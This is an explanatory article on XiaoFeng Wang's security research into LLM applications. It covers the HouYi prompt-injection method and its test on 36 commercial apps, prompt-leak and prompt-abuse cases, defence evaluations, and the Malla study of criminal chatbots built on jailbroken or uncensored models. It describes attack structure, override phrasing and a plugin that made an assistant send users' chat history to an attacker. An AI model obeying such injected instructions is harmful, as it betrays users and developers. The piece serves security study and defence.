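# XiaoFeng Wang on Security Risks in Applications Built on Large Language Models

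## Who XiaoFeng Wang is and what he has said about LLM applications

XiaoFeng Wang is a computer security researcher at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He spent most of his career at Indiana University Bloomington, where he looked for security flaws in software already in use, such as web services, phone apps and smart speakers. Since 2023, part of his work has been on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and generate text in response to a prompt.

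Companies rarely sell such a model on its own. They build LLM-integrated applications, such as writing assistants and customer-service chatbots, which add their own instructions and interface to a model. Wang co-authored two studies of these products. One introduced an attack method called HouYi and found that 31 of the 36 commercial applications tested were vulnerable to it. The other, "Malla", examined 212 malicious applications made to help criminals write malware or phishing emails. The study also uses "Malla" as its term for an application of this kind.

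### Career

Wang studied computer science in Nanjing and Shanghai and received a PhD in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University in 2004. He joined Indiana University that year as an assistant professor, became an associate professor in 2010 and a full professor in 2015, and held the James H. Rudy Professorship from 2017. In 2023 he became associate dean for research in the university's school of informatics and computing. He was the founding director of the Center for Distributed Confidential Computing, a project of eight universities and colleges funded by the US National Science Foundation. Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it, usually inside an isolated part of the processor.

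He moved to NTU in July 2025 and is a President's Chair Professor and Associate Vice President for Cybersecurity there. Since January 2026 he has also headed the computing division of NTU's College of Computing and Data Science. He was named a fellow of the engineers' association IEEE in 2019, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in its class of 2022, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in its class of 2023. IEEE and ACM both cited his work in systems security and privacy, and IEEE specifically mentioned the privacy of genetic data.

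LLM applications are a small part of Wang's research. NTU's *New Faculty at CCDS (2025)* lists his interests as confidential computing, trustworthy AI, AI-powered security analysis, healthcare privacy, connected devices, mobile networks and cybercrime. It also credits him with work on "real-world threats that traditional security defences overlook", a description that fits both LLM studies. *XiaoFeng Wang 0001*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists the 2024 LLM papers among others on video streaming, illicit drug promotion and cryptocurrency exchanges.

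### How an LLM-integrated application works

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (the HouYi paper), Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe the usual design of these applications. The developer writes a built-in prompt, a set of hidden instructions with a gap for the user's input. In their example, the prompt tells the model to answer the following question as a kind assistant, and the gap comes next. When a user asks, say, how long to boil an egg, the application puts the question into the gap and sends the combined text to the model. The application then shows the model's reply to the user or passes it to another program, which may fetch data or take action on the user's behalf. Some applications repeat this process several times before the user sees anything.

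This design is vulnerable because it joins the developer's text and a stranger's into one input, with no dependable boundary between the instructions and the material they apply to. Suppose that instead of asking about eggs, the user types an order to disregard the earlier sentence and print a greeting. If the model prints the greeting, the user has carried out a prompt injection, which is input written so that the model treats it as an instruction and departs from the built-in prompt.

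This one does no damage, but attackers can use the same technique to cause harm. A prompt leak makes the application reveal its built-in prompt, which for a simple product may be most of what the developer has to sell. Prompt abuse makes the application do unrelated work, such as writing someone's code, while the developer pays for the computing.

Liu and colleagues modelled their attack on SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for a name or a search term, and the database runs them. They wrote that an attack works when the LLM reads the attacker's text as a question to answer rather than as data to analyse. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks common software weaknesses, had by then already put prompt injection at the top of its list for LLMs.

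In the attacks described so far, the attacker is the user, so the injection is direct. In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in a web page, an email or other material the application reads. Suppose the kind assistant can also open web pages, and the user asks it to summarise a recipe. The recipe site's operator has added a line addressed to the model. The user has typed nothing unusual and may never see that line. Liu and colleagues describe this variant, which other researchers had already studied, but their own tests cover only attackers who type into the application.

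That limit matters more now than it did in 2023, because many applications have since become agents, which read outside material and act on it with little supervision. SmarterArticles' blog essay *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point, according to which detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost one per cent of all prompts the company observed. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that in July four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One target was Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the web browser.

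Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak prompt gets a model to produce content that its provider trained it to refuse, such as malware. The greeting in the example violates the developer's instructions but none of the provider's rules, so it is a prompt injection, not a jailbreak. A user can also jailbreak a bare model, which has no application around it and so no built-in prompt to override.

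The distinction is useful for reading the two studies because the attacker is different in each. In HouYi the developer is honest and the user attacks, while in the malicious applications that Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected in *Malla*, the developer breaks the rules. Many of these products contain a jailbreak prompt, so the customer only has to type a request. Others instead run on an uncensored model, which in this study means one that generates harmful content without filtering or refusal. Lin and colleagues call a Malla a "service" if its maker sells it for profit and a "project" if it is publicly accessible.

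### Who can be harmed, and who is responsible

A direct injection mainly harms the developer. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who steals a built-in prompt can copy the service at no cost, and that someone who takes over the model behind it can use the computing power for free. They estimate the possible losses across the industry at millions of dollars. An indirect injection harms the user, because the application follows someone else's instructions with the user's access. The developer is partly responsible in both cases, having decided how outside text reaches the model and what its output can trigger.

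The model provider is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Lin and colleagues write that providers address misuse by publishing usage policies, training their models to refuse harmful requests, and running moderation tools that check the output. Providers are also victims in a sense, because the makers of Mallas use their models, most often OpenAI's, in violation of their rules. A provider that releases a model for anyone to download gives up much of this control. Meta did so with Llama 2, and other people then made an uncensored version that some Mallas later ran on.

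Developers may reach the public through a hosting platform, a site such as Poe or FlowGPT where anyone can publish an application built on someone else's model. The platform does not have to write the prompt or train the model, but it decides which applications stay online.

An LLM application can also call plugins, which are third-party software that fetches data or acts for the user and brings in text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration in which researchers at the security firm Invariant Labs built a plugin that offered a random fact of the day. The plugin later changed its own description, which the user's assistant reads, and the new description made the assistant send the user's WhatsApp history to a phone number the attacker controlled. The user never had to approve the malicious tool, because the attack worked through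 a WhatsApp plugin the user had already approved. Wang was studying this kind of third-party code in phones and team chat systems before LLM applications became common.

These roles overlap, and some victims hold none of them. If a criminal puts a Malla on a hosting platform and a customer uses it to write phishing emails, the victims are the people who open those emails, and they may never have used an LLM.

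### What Wang has said himself

Wang has said little in public about LLM applications in his own name, so his views must mostly be inferred from papers he co-wrote. His clearest remarks are from September 2024, when *Fast Company* quoted him on Malla. Slashdot's *The Underground World of Black-Market AI Chatbots is Thriving* (2024) reproduces the passage. Wang said it was a good stage to begin studying these services because "we don't want to wait until the big harm has already been done", and that the researchers wanted to get ahead of the attackers.

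Wang presented malicious LLM services as an early-stage problem, and he did not say in that passage that they had already caused large-scale harm.

A retelling of the same article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance has Wang going further, though mostly in paraphrase. In it, he holds that some manipulation of LLMs is unavoidable, so the industry should build strong guardrails to limit the damage, and that researchers need to know how the underground services work before they can find suitable remedies. These views are unsurprising from a co-author of Malla, but the retelling is careless. It attributes findings about phishing emails and undetected malware to "a separate study" when they are in the Malla paper itself. The guardrails remark is therefore safer to read as a rough report of his position than as his wording.

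Two other statements in that article are easily mistaken for Wang's. Zilong Lin, the first author of Malla, observed that most of these services exist mainly to make money. Andrew Hundt of Carnegie Mellon, who is not an author of the study, called for laws to make LLM companies act more responsibly.

Other coverage adds few quotes from Wang himself. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde* also reported on the study. *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models* (Iyer, 2024), a January article for Tech Policy Press, quotes the paper several times but does not quote Wang individually. The paper's four authors jointly wrote the sharpest line it quotes, which describes a "laissez-faire approach" among hosting platforms as fertile ground for misuse.

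His one known talk on the wider subject is a keynote at the 2024 ACM Asia Conference on Computer and Communications Security, which dblp lists under his name alone as "Security Of AI, By AI and For AI". The title is thin evidence of his views, but it matches three lines of his recent research: making AI systems trustworthy, using AI to find flaws in other software, and building protected hardware environments where AI can handle sensitive data. Attacks on LLM applications would belong to the first.

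From 2025 on, the record consists of joint papers. One examines how an LLM server's response times can leak information. *Topic-FlipRAG*, which is closer to indirect injection, examines how an attacker can slant the opinions in a system's answers by exploiting the way it looks up documents before answering. A third measures how the web crawlers behind LLM services treat robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. In 2026 he co-authored a paper on LLM-driven agents that scrape websites. He has evidently kept working on the subject, but none of these papers is a personal statement of what developers or platforms should do.

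### His part in the two papers

Zilong Lin, Jian Cui, Xiaojing Liao and Wang, listed in that order, wrote Malla while at Indiana and published it at the 2024 USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main conferences in the field. In computer security, the last author is often a senior researcher who supervised the work, but the order of names doesn't establish who did what. Malla continues earlier work by Lin, Liao and Wang on online crime, including a 2022 paper on how drug sellers manipulate local business searches.

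His connection to HouYi is looser. The first version, from June 2023, does not list him, and dblp does not include the paper among his 2023 publications. The current version lists him sixth of eleven authors, with an Indiana address. The fifth author, Zihao Wang, was also at Indiana and has written many other papers with him. The first two authors and the last were at NTU, which XiaoFeng Wang joined only in 2025. It is unclear what he contributed between the two versions. HouYi's claims should therefore be attributed to Liu and colleagues as a group. Malla, the study XiaoFeng Wang spoke for in the press, is the better guide to his own views.

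## Attack tests on 36 commercial applications

### Why known attacks mostly failed

Before building HouYi, Liu and colleagues tested whether existing prompt injections worked on commercial products. They took three techniques from research papers and industry examples. The first simply adds a command to the input. The second puts line breaks or similar characters before the command so that it looks separate from the text above it. The third tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, as in the greeting example.

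The researchers chose ten applications from SuperTools, an online directory of AI products, two from each of five categories: chatbots, writing assistants, coding assistants, business analysis and creative writing. They used each technique to try to make the application print a greeting, name the capital of the United States and repeat its built-in prompt, with five attempts at each task.

Most of these attacks failed. Both chatbots printed the greeting and named the capital, but chatbots are meant to answer questions. One coding assistant, which writes web pages, produced the greeting in four of five attempts, but only as part of web-page code, which was arguably still its intended use. No application repeated its prompt.

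Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to the applications' design. Many applications treat the input as data to analyse rather than a question to answer. One product, which they call DecisionAI (most names in their paper are aliases), lists the pros and cons of a decision the user is considering. When they typed an order to print a greeting, it reworded the order and then listed its pros and cons. Other applications wrote about the word "ignore" when told to ignore their instructions.

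Strict formats also hindered some attacks, because some applications accept or display only text in a certain format. On the web-page assistant, an attack seemed more likely to work once the researchers also asked for the answer in the format the page expected. This suggests that the model was open to injection and only the display was blocking it. The developers had apparently not meant these format rules as a defence.

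Finally, some applications work through several steps and set a time limit for each. An injected command can make the model generate text for so long that the application times out before it displays anything.

### How HouYi builds an attack

The researchers modeled their way around these obstacles on SQL injection. Suppose a website builds a database command by putting whatever a visitor types between quotation marks. A visitor who types a closing quotation mark ends the quoted text early, and the database reads the rest of the input as part of the command. The visitor can then add a condition that is always true, followed by a symbol that makes the database ignore the rest of the original command.

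Telling a model to ignore its instructions doesn't end the task set by the built-in prompt, and the model often treats the order as more material for that task. Liu and colleagues concluded that an attack needs text that ends the task, and that this text has to suit the particular application.

A HouYi attack therefore has three parts:

- The **framework** is an ordinary request of the kind the application expects, which helps the reply pass its format checks.
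- The **separator** closes that request, so that the model reads what follows as a new instruction.
- The **disruptor** is what the attacker actually wants, in a form the application will display and short enough to finish in time.

HouYi uses three kinds of separators: line breaks and other special characters, a switch to another language, which tends to make a natural break in the context, and sentences that conclude the task, for instance by asking the model to explain the work it has just done. The researchers also ran HouYi with one kind at a time. It found the fewest vulnerable applications with special characters alone and more with concluding sentences, while language switching broke one application that neither of the others could. The full version, which combines all three, found the most.

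HouYi produces these attacks in a loop. It sends the application example questions based on its documentation, then uses an LLM to infer from the replies the application's purpose, the kind of question it expects and the format it uses. HouYi then writes and sends an attack and uses an LLM to evaluate the reply. If the attack fails, HouYi tries a new framework and a different kind of separator. If it succeeds, HouYi keeps both and swaps in the next disruptor, so attacking the same application again takes less work. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's access and never sees the application's built-in prompt or underlying model.

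### Results

For the main test, the researchers added 26 applications from the same directory, for a total of 36. They tried to make each application do five things: leak its built-in prompt, write an unrelated program, add a set phrase to its reply, write a spam email, and produce text that coaxes users into giving their age. They made five attempts at each goal and counted an application as vulnerable if they achieved any of them. Of the 36 applications, 31 (86.1 per cent) were vulnerable. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, a workspace product with more than 20 million users.

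In 27 of the 31 vulnerable applications, every attempt at every applicable goal succeeded. Prompt leaks were less common, occurring in 13 applications. Liu and colleagues marked prompt leaking as not applicable to the other 18, some of which may not have a conventional built-in prompt. They warn that a model can generate a plausible but false prompt, so an outsider can't be sure a leak is genuine until the vendor confirms it.

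The 86.1 per cent figure is probably somewhat high. In the pilot, the researchers did not count it as a real success when two chatbots answered general questions. Yet the main test counts the same two chatbots, and several similar products, as vulnerable because they wrote a program or added a phrase, which many chatbots would do for any user who asked plainly. The same result is stronger evidence of a vulnerability in a product with a narrow job, such as drawing mind maps. The prompt leaks don't have this problem.

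Five applications resisted the attacks. Three of them write stories, marketing copy and product websites, and run on models specialised for those tasks. The fourth, a learning game, parses, refines and reformats the model's output before the user sees it. The fifth, a meditation app, combines its LLM with a text-to-speech model. The authors don't attribute the resistance of any of the five to a warning in the built-in prompt.

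### The Writesonic leak and the Parea abuse

Writesonic, a writing assistant, had over 200,000 active users at the time. An attack that switched languages made it print its built-in prompt, and its developers confirmed the leak. One instruction was to present the company's products as the best choice whenever a user asked for a comparison, so such a leak can embarrass a company as well as help its competitors.

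Liu and colleagues then used the prompt to build a copy of the product and found that its answers were very similar to the original's. This is weak evidence that they had reproduced the product, because they report only one test question, which was to name the capital of the United States. Lin and colleagues later used prompt leaking to find out how criminal applications worked.

Parea rewrites its users' prompts so that they get better answers from ChatGPT. The researchers gave it a simple question to improve, asked it to explain its revision, and added a request for a sorting program, which it wrote. Parea was free to use, so the developer paid the whole cost. The authors estimated how much this could come to, counting in tokens, the words or pieces of words by which providers charge:

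90,000 tokens a minute × $0.002 per 1,000 tokens = $0.18 a minute

$0.18 a minute × 1,440 minutes = $259.20 a day

The 90,000 comes from OpenAI's limits on how fast a customer could use its models. The result is therefore a maximum, reached only if someone abuses the application at the full rate all day and night. If all 31 vulnerable applications lost that much every day for a year, the total would be about $2.9 million. That is consistent with the paper's estimate of millions of dollars in losses, though the paper doesn't show the calculation.

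### Six defences that developers could add

Developers were already trading advice on how to stop prompt injection. Liu and colleagues added six of the suggested defences to open-source applications and attacked them with HouYi:

- **Instruction defence:** the built-in prompt warns the model about the text that follows.
- **Post-prompting:** the user's input goes first and the developer's instructions come after it.
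- **Random sequence enclosure:** a random string of characters marks each end of the user's input.
- **Sandwich defence:** the developer's instructions appear both before and after the input.
- **XML tagging:** labelled tags surround the input, preferably with a step that disables any tags the user has typed.
- **Separate LLM evaluation:** a second model checks the input for signs of an attack.

HouYi could get around all six defences. This conclusion is based on inspecting results by hand, and the paper gives no success rate for any of the defences, so the test doesn't show which one hindered an attacker most. The first five only change the text that the model reads. The sixth adds a separate check by another LLM, which an attacker may also be able to fool.

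The study also dates from 2023. The applications ran on models of that period, and the researchers expected some of the vulnerabilities to disappear as models and products changed. Their sample came from a single directory of trending products, so the 86.1 per cent is not an estimate for LLM applications in general. They did not test indirect injection.

### Later tests of these defences

Practitioners still regard the problem as serious. OWASP's August 2026 list of security risks for LLM applications again ranks prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few cases have been recorded. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* sets out the list, which also includes "hidden context exposure" and "unbounded consumption", the nearest equivalents to prompt leak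 and prompt abuse.

*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, December 2025) is the closest thing to a repeat of the HouYi test. It used a modified HouYi against Jatmo, a defence in which the developer takes a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions and trains it for a single task. The task here was summarising beauty product reviews. On three small models trained this way, the attacks succeeded 9.68, 11.11 and 25 per cent of the time on average. Every attack succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general instruction-following model that Suri and McCrae trained on the same reviews.

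This fits the HouYi result, in which three of the five resistant applications ran on specialised models. Among the three small models, though, the more resistant a model was to the attacks, the less closely its summaries matched the reference summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries matched best, but that is weak evidence of their quality because GPT-3.5 had written the references. All four models were old by late 2025, so the retest provides little evidence of how a current application would do.

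A newer and much broader study of prompt leaks, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* by Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Poe. In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts, with rates between 81 and 93.5 per cent on each platform. The researchers asked developers to confirm the leaks where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the output was consistent in at least seven of ten repeats and two reviewers agreed.

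Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, and 1.6 per cent contained access secrets. One popular travel planner's prompt included the key to its map service. About 52 per cent of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure, so such instructions often fail. Yang and colleagues don't report how common they were among the applications that didn't leak, so it is hard to say how much the instructions help.

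The same team compared seven defences on three small open models, scoring leaks from 1 (almost nothing) to 10. Four defences that add or reword text in the prompt scored between 5.25 and 7.09, and the models stayed useful for normal work. Two that replace the written prompt with learned numbers scored below 2, but the quality of normal replies dropped sharply. A detector that looked for leaks in the output scored between these two groups on two of the three models, and it also lowered the quality of replies.

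To explain why warnings fail, the researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of its input as it writes. In successful attacks, attention had already shifted from the warning to the attacker's request by the first word of the reply. The researchers' own defence adds learned numbers after the warning to draw attention back to it. This defence protected about as well as the strongest alternatives and degraded normal replies less, but setting it up requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have.

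Developers may overrate these defences partly because short tests make them look stronger than they are. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a built-in prompt and had an LLM try to extract them from Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacker made ten attempts per round and adjusted its approach based on the replies. The table shows the round in which it first got a near-complete leak.

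| Defence | Near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Pattern filter and second model, both screening the input | Round 39 |
| Warnings in the built-in prompt | Round 49 |
| XML tags around the input | Round 84 |
| Built-in prompt labelled as higher priority than the input | Round 247 |
| Sandwich defence | Round 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |

After 25 rounds, the sandwich defence had looked nearly sound, with a leak rate of 0.4 per cent. The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the built-in prompt, and the researchers detected no leaks in 15,000 attacks on it. But their test for leaks, like the filter, looked for exact text. A paraphrased or encoded secret could have passed the filter without being counted, so the perfect score is partly a result of how they measured leaks. Most of the researchers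 also work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

Even so, other researchers have found the same weakness in fixed-attack tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences under fixed attacks and under attacks that adjust to each defence. On one small model, the average success rate of the strongest attack rose from 21.7 per cent when attacks were fixed to 41.8 per cent when they adjusted.

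### Defences in the system's design

Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database can never read the input as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks misleads developers into expecting a similar fix for LLMs. David C points out that a model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. HouYi's analogy with SQL injection therefore helps explain the attack but is a poor guide to preventing it.

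David C advises developers to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to use ordinary code to limit what the model can do when that happens. For example, while an application is reading a stranger's email, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. Marking outside text with tags is still worth doing because it makes attacks harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also describes tags and warnings as useful, but not as a hard security boundary. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write in *SoK* that the field now broadly agrees that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

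Limited experimental evidence supports the design approach. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each action an agent attempts against a set of rules before the action takes effect. Progent reduced the success rate of indirect injections from 25.8 per cent to 4.2 per cent. An attack written specifically to get past Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time.

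The authors, who work at a startup, used one weak model and one hand-written attack, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack might succeed. For comparison, they cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve published defences that rely on the model or on detecting malicious text. Attackers who adapted to those defences broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The two experiments differ too much for their numbers to be compared directly, but the results favour rules outside the model over better wording in the prompt.

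Rules about actions do little for a product that only writes text. Parea took no forbidden action when it wrote the sorting program, but its developer paid for work the product wasn't meant to do. A cap on each user's consumption would have limited the loss whatever the model wrote. For prompt leaks, Deep and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt and leaving sensitive operations to separate code, so that the model has no password to reveal.

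Some developers leave their LLM accounts open to anyone who inspects their app's network traffic, so an attacker doesn't need prompt injection. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, tested 444 iPhone apps with LLM features. They found that 282 exposed access to the developer's LLM service in this way and confirmed that 146 were fully exploitable. In a third of the leaking apps, the developer's server required no credentials. The harm is the same as in prompt abuse, but the losses can be much larger. In an earlier theft of LLM keys cited in the paper, the potential loss exceeded $46,000 a day.

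Three months after the researchers reported the problem, 28 per cent of the vulnerable apps had fixed it. Their figures for the rest conflict. The abstract lists 72 per cent as still exploitable, but the findings list only 66 such apps. The study's lead author, the undergraduate Eric Gao, said the cause was that developers add AI to make their apps look fascinating and "don't have security in mind". Roberts (2026) quotes him in *Developers beware*, Wake Forest University's August announcement of the study.

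## A survey of malicious LLM services and where they are hosted

In the Malla study, Lin and colleagues counted the malicious applications they could find, traced the models behind them and tested how well the applications worked.

### How the authors found 212 applications

Only 14 of the 212 were services, which are sold for profit. To find them, Wang and his colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023, and searched them for 145 keywords related to LLMs. After filtering the results with GPT-4 and checking the rest by hand, they had 25 listings from 11 sellers.

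The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. Their university's review board approved the purchases under rules such as asking for a free sample first and not trying to identify the seller. One seller became suspicious when they asked how well the product worked, and refused to deal with them. Three others took payment and sent nothing.

The other 198 were projects on the hosting platforms Poe and FlowGPT. The researchers searched both sites with 73 keywords drawn from the service listings and found 749 applications. A classifier for "not safe for work" text flagged 571 of them based on their titles, descriptions and visible prompts. The researchers took requests for malware, phishing emails and scam websites from the sellers' advertisements and sent each request to these applications three times. They counted a project as a Malla if at least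 one of the three answers was valid, meaning that the code compiled, the email was easy to read or the web page worked in a browser. They found 125 such projects on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

This is a lenient test. An application that gives a usable answer one time in ten would still pass on a single request 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³), and the test used 45 requests. The paper reports no comparison with ordinary chatbots, so it is unclear how many of them would also have passed. The classifier detects indecent text rather than crime, so it may well have picked up erotic role-play.

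Still, most of the 198 probably didn't pass by luck. On average, about 26 per cent of the answers to malware requests on Poe and 30 per cent on FlowGPT contained code that compiled. Nearly all the projects also had jailbreak prompts. So 198 is a reasonable count of applications that could help a criminal and whose makers had tried to switch off a model's refusals. It probably overcounts applications made *for* criminals, since people also jailbreak models out of curiosity or to write erotic fiction. It also misses any project whose description avoided the keywords.

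The same doubt applies to the usage figures. The average Malla project on FlowGPT had been used 10,603 times, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary applications. The researchers treat this as a sign of how far misuse has spread, but they didn't know what the users had asked for.

### From model to buyer

The maker of a Malla builds it on a rented or downloaded model, puts it on a private server or a hosting platform, and advertises it on underground forums. Buyers follow the advertisement to a storefront, where they usually pay in cryptocurrency.

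Much of this chain consists of ordinary businesses. One seller kept a demo copy on Poe from July 2023 to at least March 2024, against the platform's rules. Three services used standard online shop software that accepts cryptocurrency, and a fourth had its shop on a mainstream web host. Three of these four shops were still open in June 2024.

Subscriptions cost up to $199 a month. The researchers compare this with a computer worm on sale for $399 and conclude that Mallas are a cheaper source of malicious code. The comparison is loose, because the worm is a finished product, while a Malla's customer gets code that may not work. A service at $120 a month also did worse in the researchers' tests than one sold for $10.

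### Uncensored models and jailbroken ones

Almost all the projects used a jailbreak prompt with a commercial model. Of the 198 projects, 174 used GPT-3.5, 16 used one of two Anthropic models, and six used GPT-4. Only two used an uncensored model.

The services used a wider mix of models. Lin and colleagues identified these by reading source code, watching network traffic and, for three services, training a classifier to recognise a model from its writing. The classifier chose among only six candidates, with precision and recall both at 0.87. The team found that three services ran on GPT-3.5, including EscapeGPT, although their conference slides record a claim that it used an uncensored model. Another service ran on an uncensored version of Llama 2.

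Three more ran on davinci-002 and davinci-003, older OpenAI models that customers could use only through the company's own servers. The study also classes these as uncensored, so its "uncensored" category isn't limited to models that can be downloaded.

Of the 198 projects, 55 hid their prompts. The researchers recovered 54 of these by prompt leaking, with a simple instruction to ignore the earlier instructions and repeat the text above. A similar instruction had failed to extract any prompts from the ten commercial products in the HouYi pilot. The Malla projects were probably easier to attack because most were plain chatbots with an added prompt.

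Some of what the sellers offered was available for free. The prompt recovered from EscapeGPT resembled one already published on a jailbreak website, and code from two other services closely matched code that GPT-3.5 produced when given public jailbreak prompts.

### How well the products worked

EscapeGPT was the best service at writing malware. Two thirds of its answers contained code that compiled, and none of that code triggered a warning from VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. WolfGPT was best at writing phishing emails. Two thirds of its emails were readable and got past a spam filter, partly because they averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services, and so contained fewer of the words the filter looks for.

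Code that compiles and evades detection may still do nothing harmful. Two security professionals examined 30 such code samples and 30 phishing pages, and found four of the samples and three of the pages harmless. The harmful code included programs to delete files and steal browser cookies.

The services did much worse against specific targets. The researchers tested two requests for exploits (programs that take advantage of a particular security flaw) from the services' advertisements. Both were for published flaws in the call-centre software VICIdial. The nine services produced 50 exploits, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Five attempted SQL injection, the right type of attack, but many of the others only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Seven exploits from two of the services did succeed on a training site built to be vulnerable, so the services could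 evidently write a textbook attack but not adapt it to real software.

The researchers also tested whether Malla phishing fools people. They recruited participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, showed each one nine emails and nine websites, and kept the answers of 83. The table shows how often participants identified each kind of material as phishing.

| Material shown | Emails | Websites |
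|---|---|---|
| Made by a Malla | 78% | 73% |
| Phishing from before GPT-3.5 | 69% | 58% |
| Genuine | 39% | 45% |

Participants spotted the Malla phishing emails more often than the older ones, but they also labelled about two in five of the genuine emails as phishing. They saw no sender addresses or links, which people often rely on outside a study. About 77 per cent of the Malla emails urgently demanded personal details, against 30 per cent of the older ones, which more often invited the reader to call a number or open an attachment. The difference in detection may therefore reflect the kind of scam more than how well the models wrote.

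Wang and his colleagues traced 84 payments made to WormGPT, the best-known service, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The payments went to its Bitcoin and Ethereum addresses, totalled $28,325 and matched its prices. But WormGPT was also one of three services that took the researchers' money and sent nothing, and other buyers complained of the same on forums. This market is hard to judge by its income, because the payments show that people were willing to pay for a criminal chatbot but not how many received one.

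Finally, the study looked for real attacks that matched the services' output. VirusTotal had no record of the malware samples, and none of 71 recent phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages was similar enough to count as a match. The study found no victim of a Malla, but the lack of matches is weak evidence that criminals weren't using Mallas, because a model rarely writes the same thing twice and 71 emails is a small sample.

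### Recommendations and the response

Lin and colleagues address most of their advice to model providers. They published 182 jailbreak prompts and the 45 requests from the sellers' advertisements, and want providers to add these to their filters and train models to refuse them. Blocking known prompts seems to help. Only 96 of the 744 public jailbreak prompts they had gathered still got GPT-3.5 to answer a request for malware, though some of the others may never have worked for that purpose. They also ask providers to offer models with strong safeguards by default, and to restrict uncensored models mainly to vetted organisations or specific research.

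The researchers want hosting platforms to set clear rules and enforce them, as mobile app stores try to do. They criticise FlowGPT for offering an uncensored model without explicit guidelines for its use. They also say payment storefronts should monitor what their customers sell. That is harder with BTCPay Server, one of the two systems they name. It is free software that a seller can install on any server, so no single company can close every shop that uses it.

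The researchers reported the projects to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. Poe asked for their names, while FlowGPT had not replied by the time the researchers submitted the paper. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 projects on Poe (69.6 per cent) and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT (86.3 per cent) were still available. The researchers found no clear evidence that their reports had led to the removal of the others.

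OpenAI had a larger effect on the services without targeting them. When it retired davinci-002 and davinci-003 in January 2024, the three services built on those models stopped working. New services replaced them, with at least seven more noted by June 2024.

### Uncensored models after Malla

Wang and two of his Malla co-authors returned to the subject a year later. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, which anyone can download and run.

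Testing all of the site's 700,000 models would have taken too long, so the researchers traced how models were related. A model is probably uncensored if its maker built it from an uncensored model or trained it on data with the refusals removed. Starting with 1,218 known examples, their program examined 17,104 models and labelled 11,598 as uncensored. The researchers tested 84 of these and judged them all to be uncensored. On average, the 84 answered 69 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 23 per cent for 22 models with safeguards.

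Three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of others, made to run on cheaper hardware, so there is less variety than the total suggests. The download figures are also a poor guide to criminal use. The most downloaded model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has almost 20 million downloads, but it is a general-purpose model released without moderation for others to build on.

Lin, Li and colleagues found more direct evidence of misuse in the applications built on these models. They identified 52 such web applications. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, some of it involving child sexual abuse, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for products such as WormGPT. A criminal who follows such instructions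 doesn't need a seller, so counting the services on sale misses part of the activity.

In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, written for the security company Intezer, Fishbein (2026) judges that the malicious LLM products sold on forums are useful for phishing and simple malware but still much less capable than leading commercial models.

### What models could do by late 2026

The failed exploits in Malla came from models that are now several generations old. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

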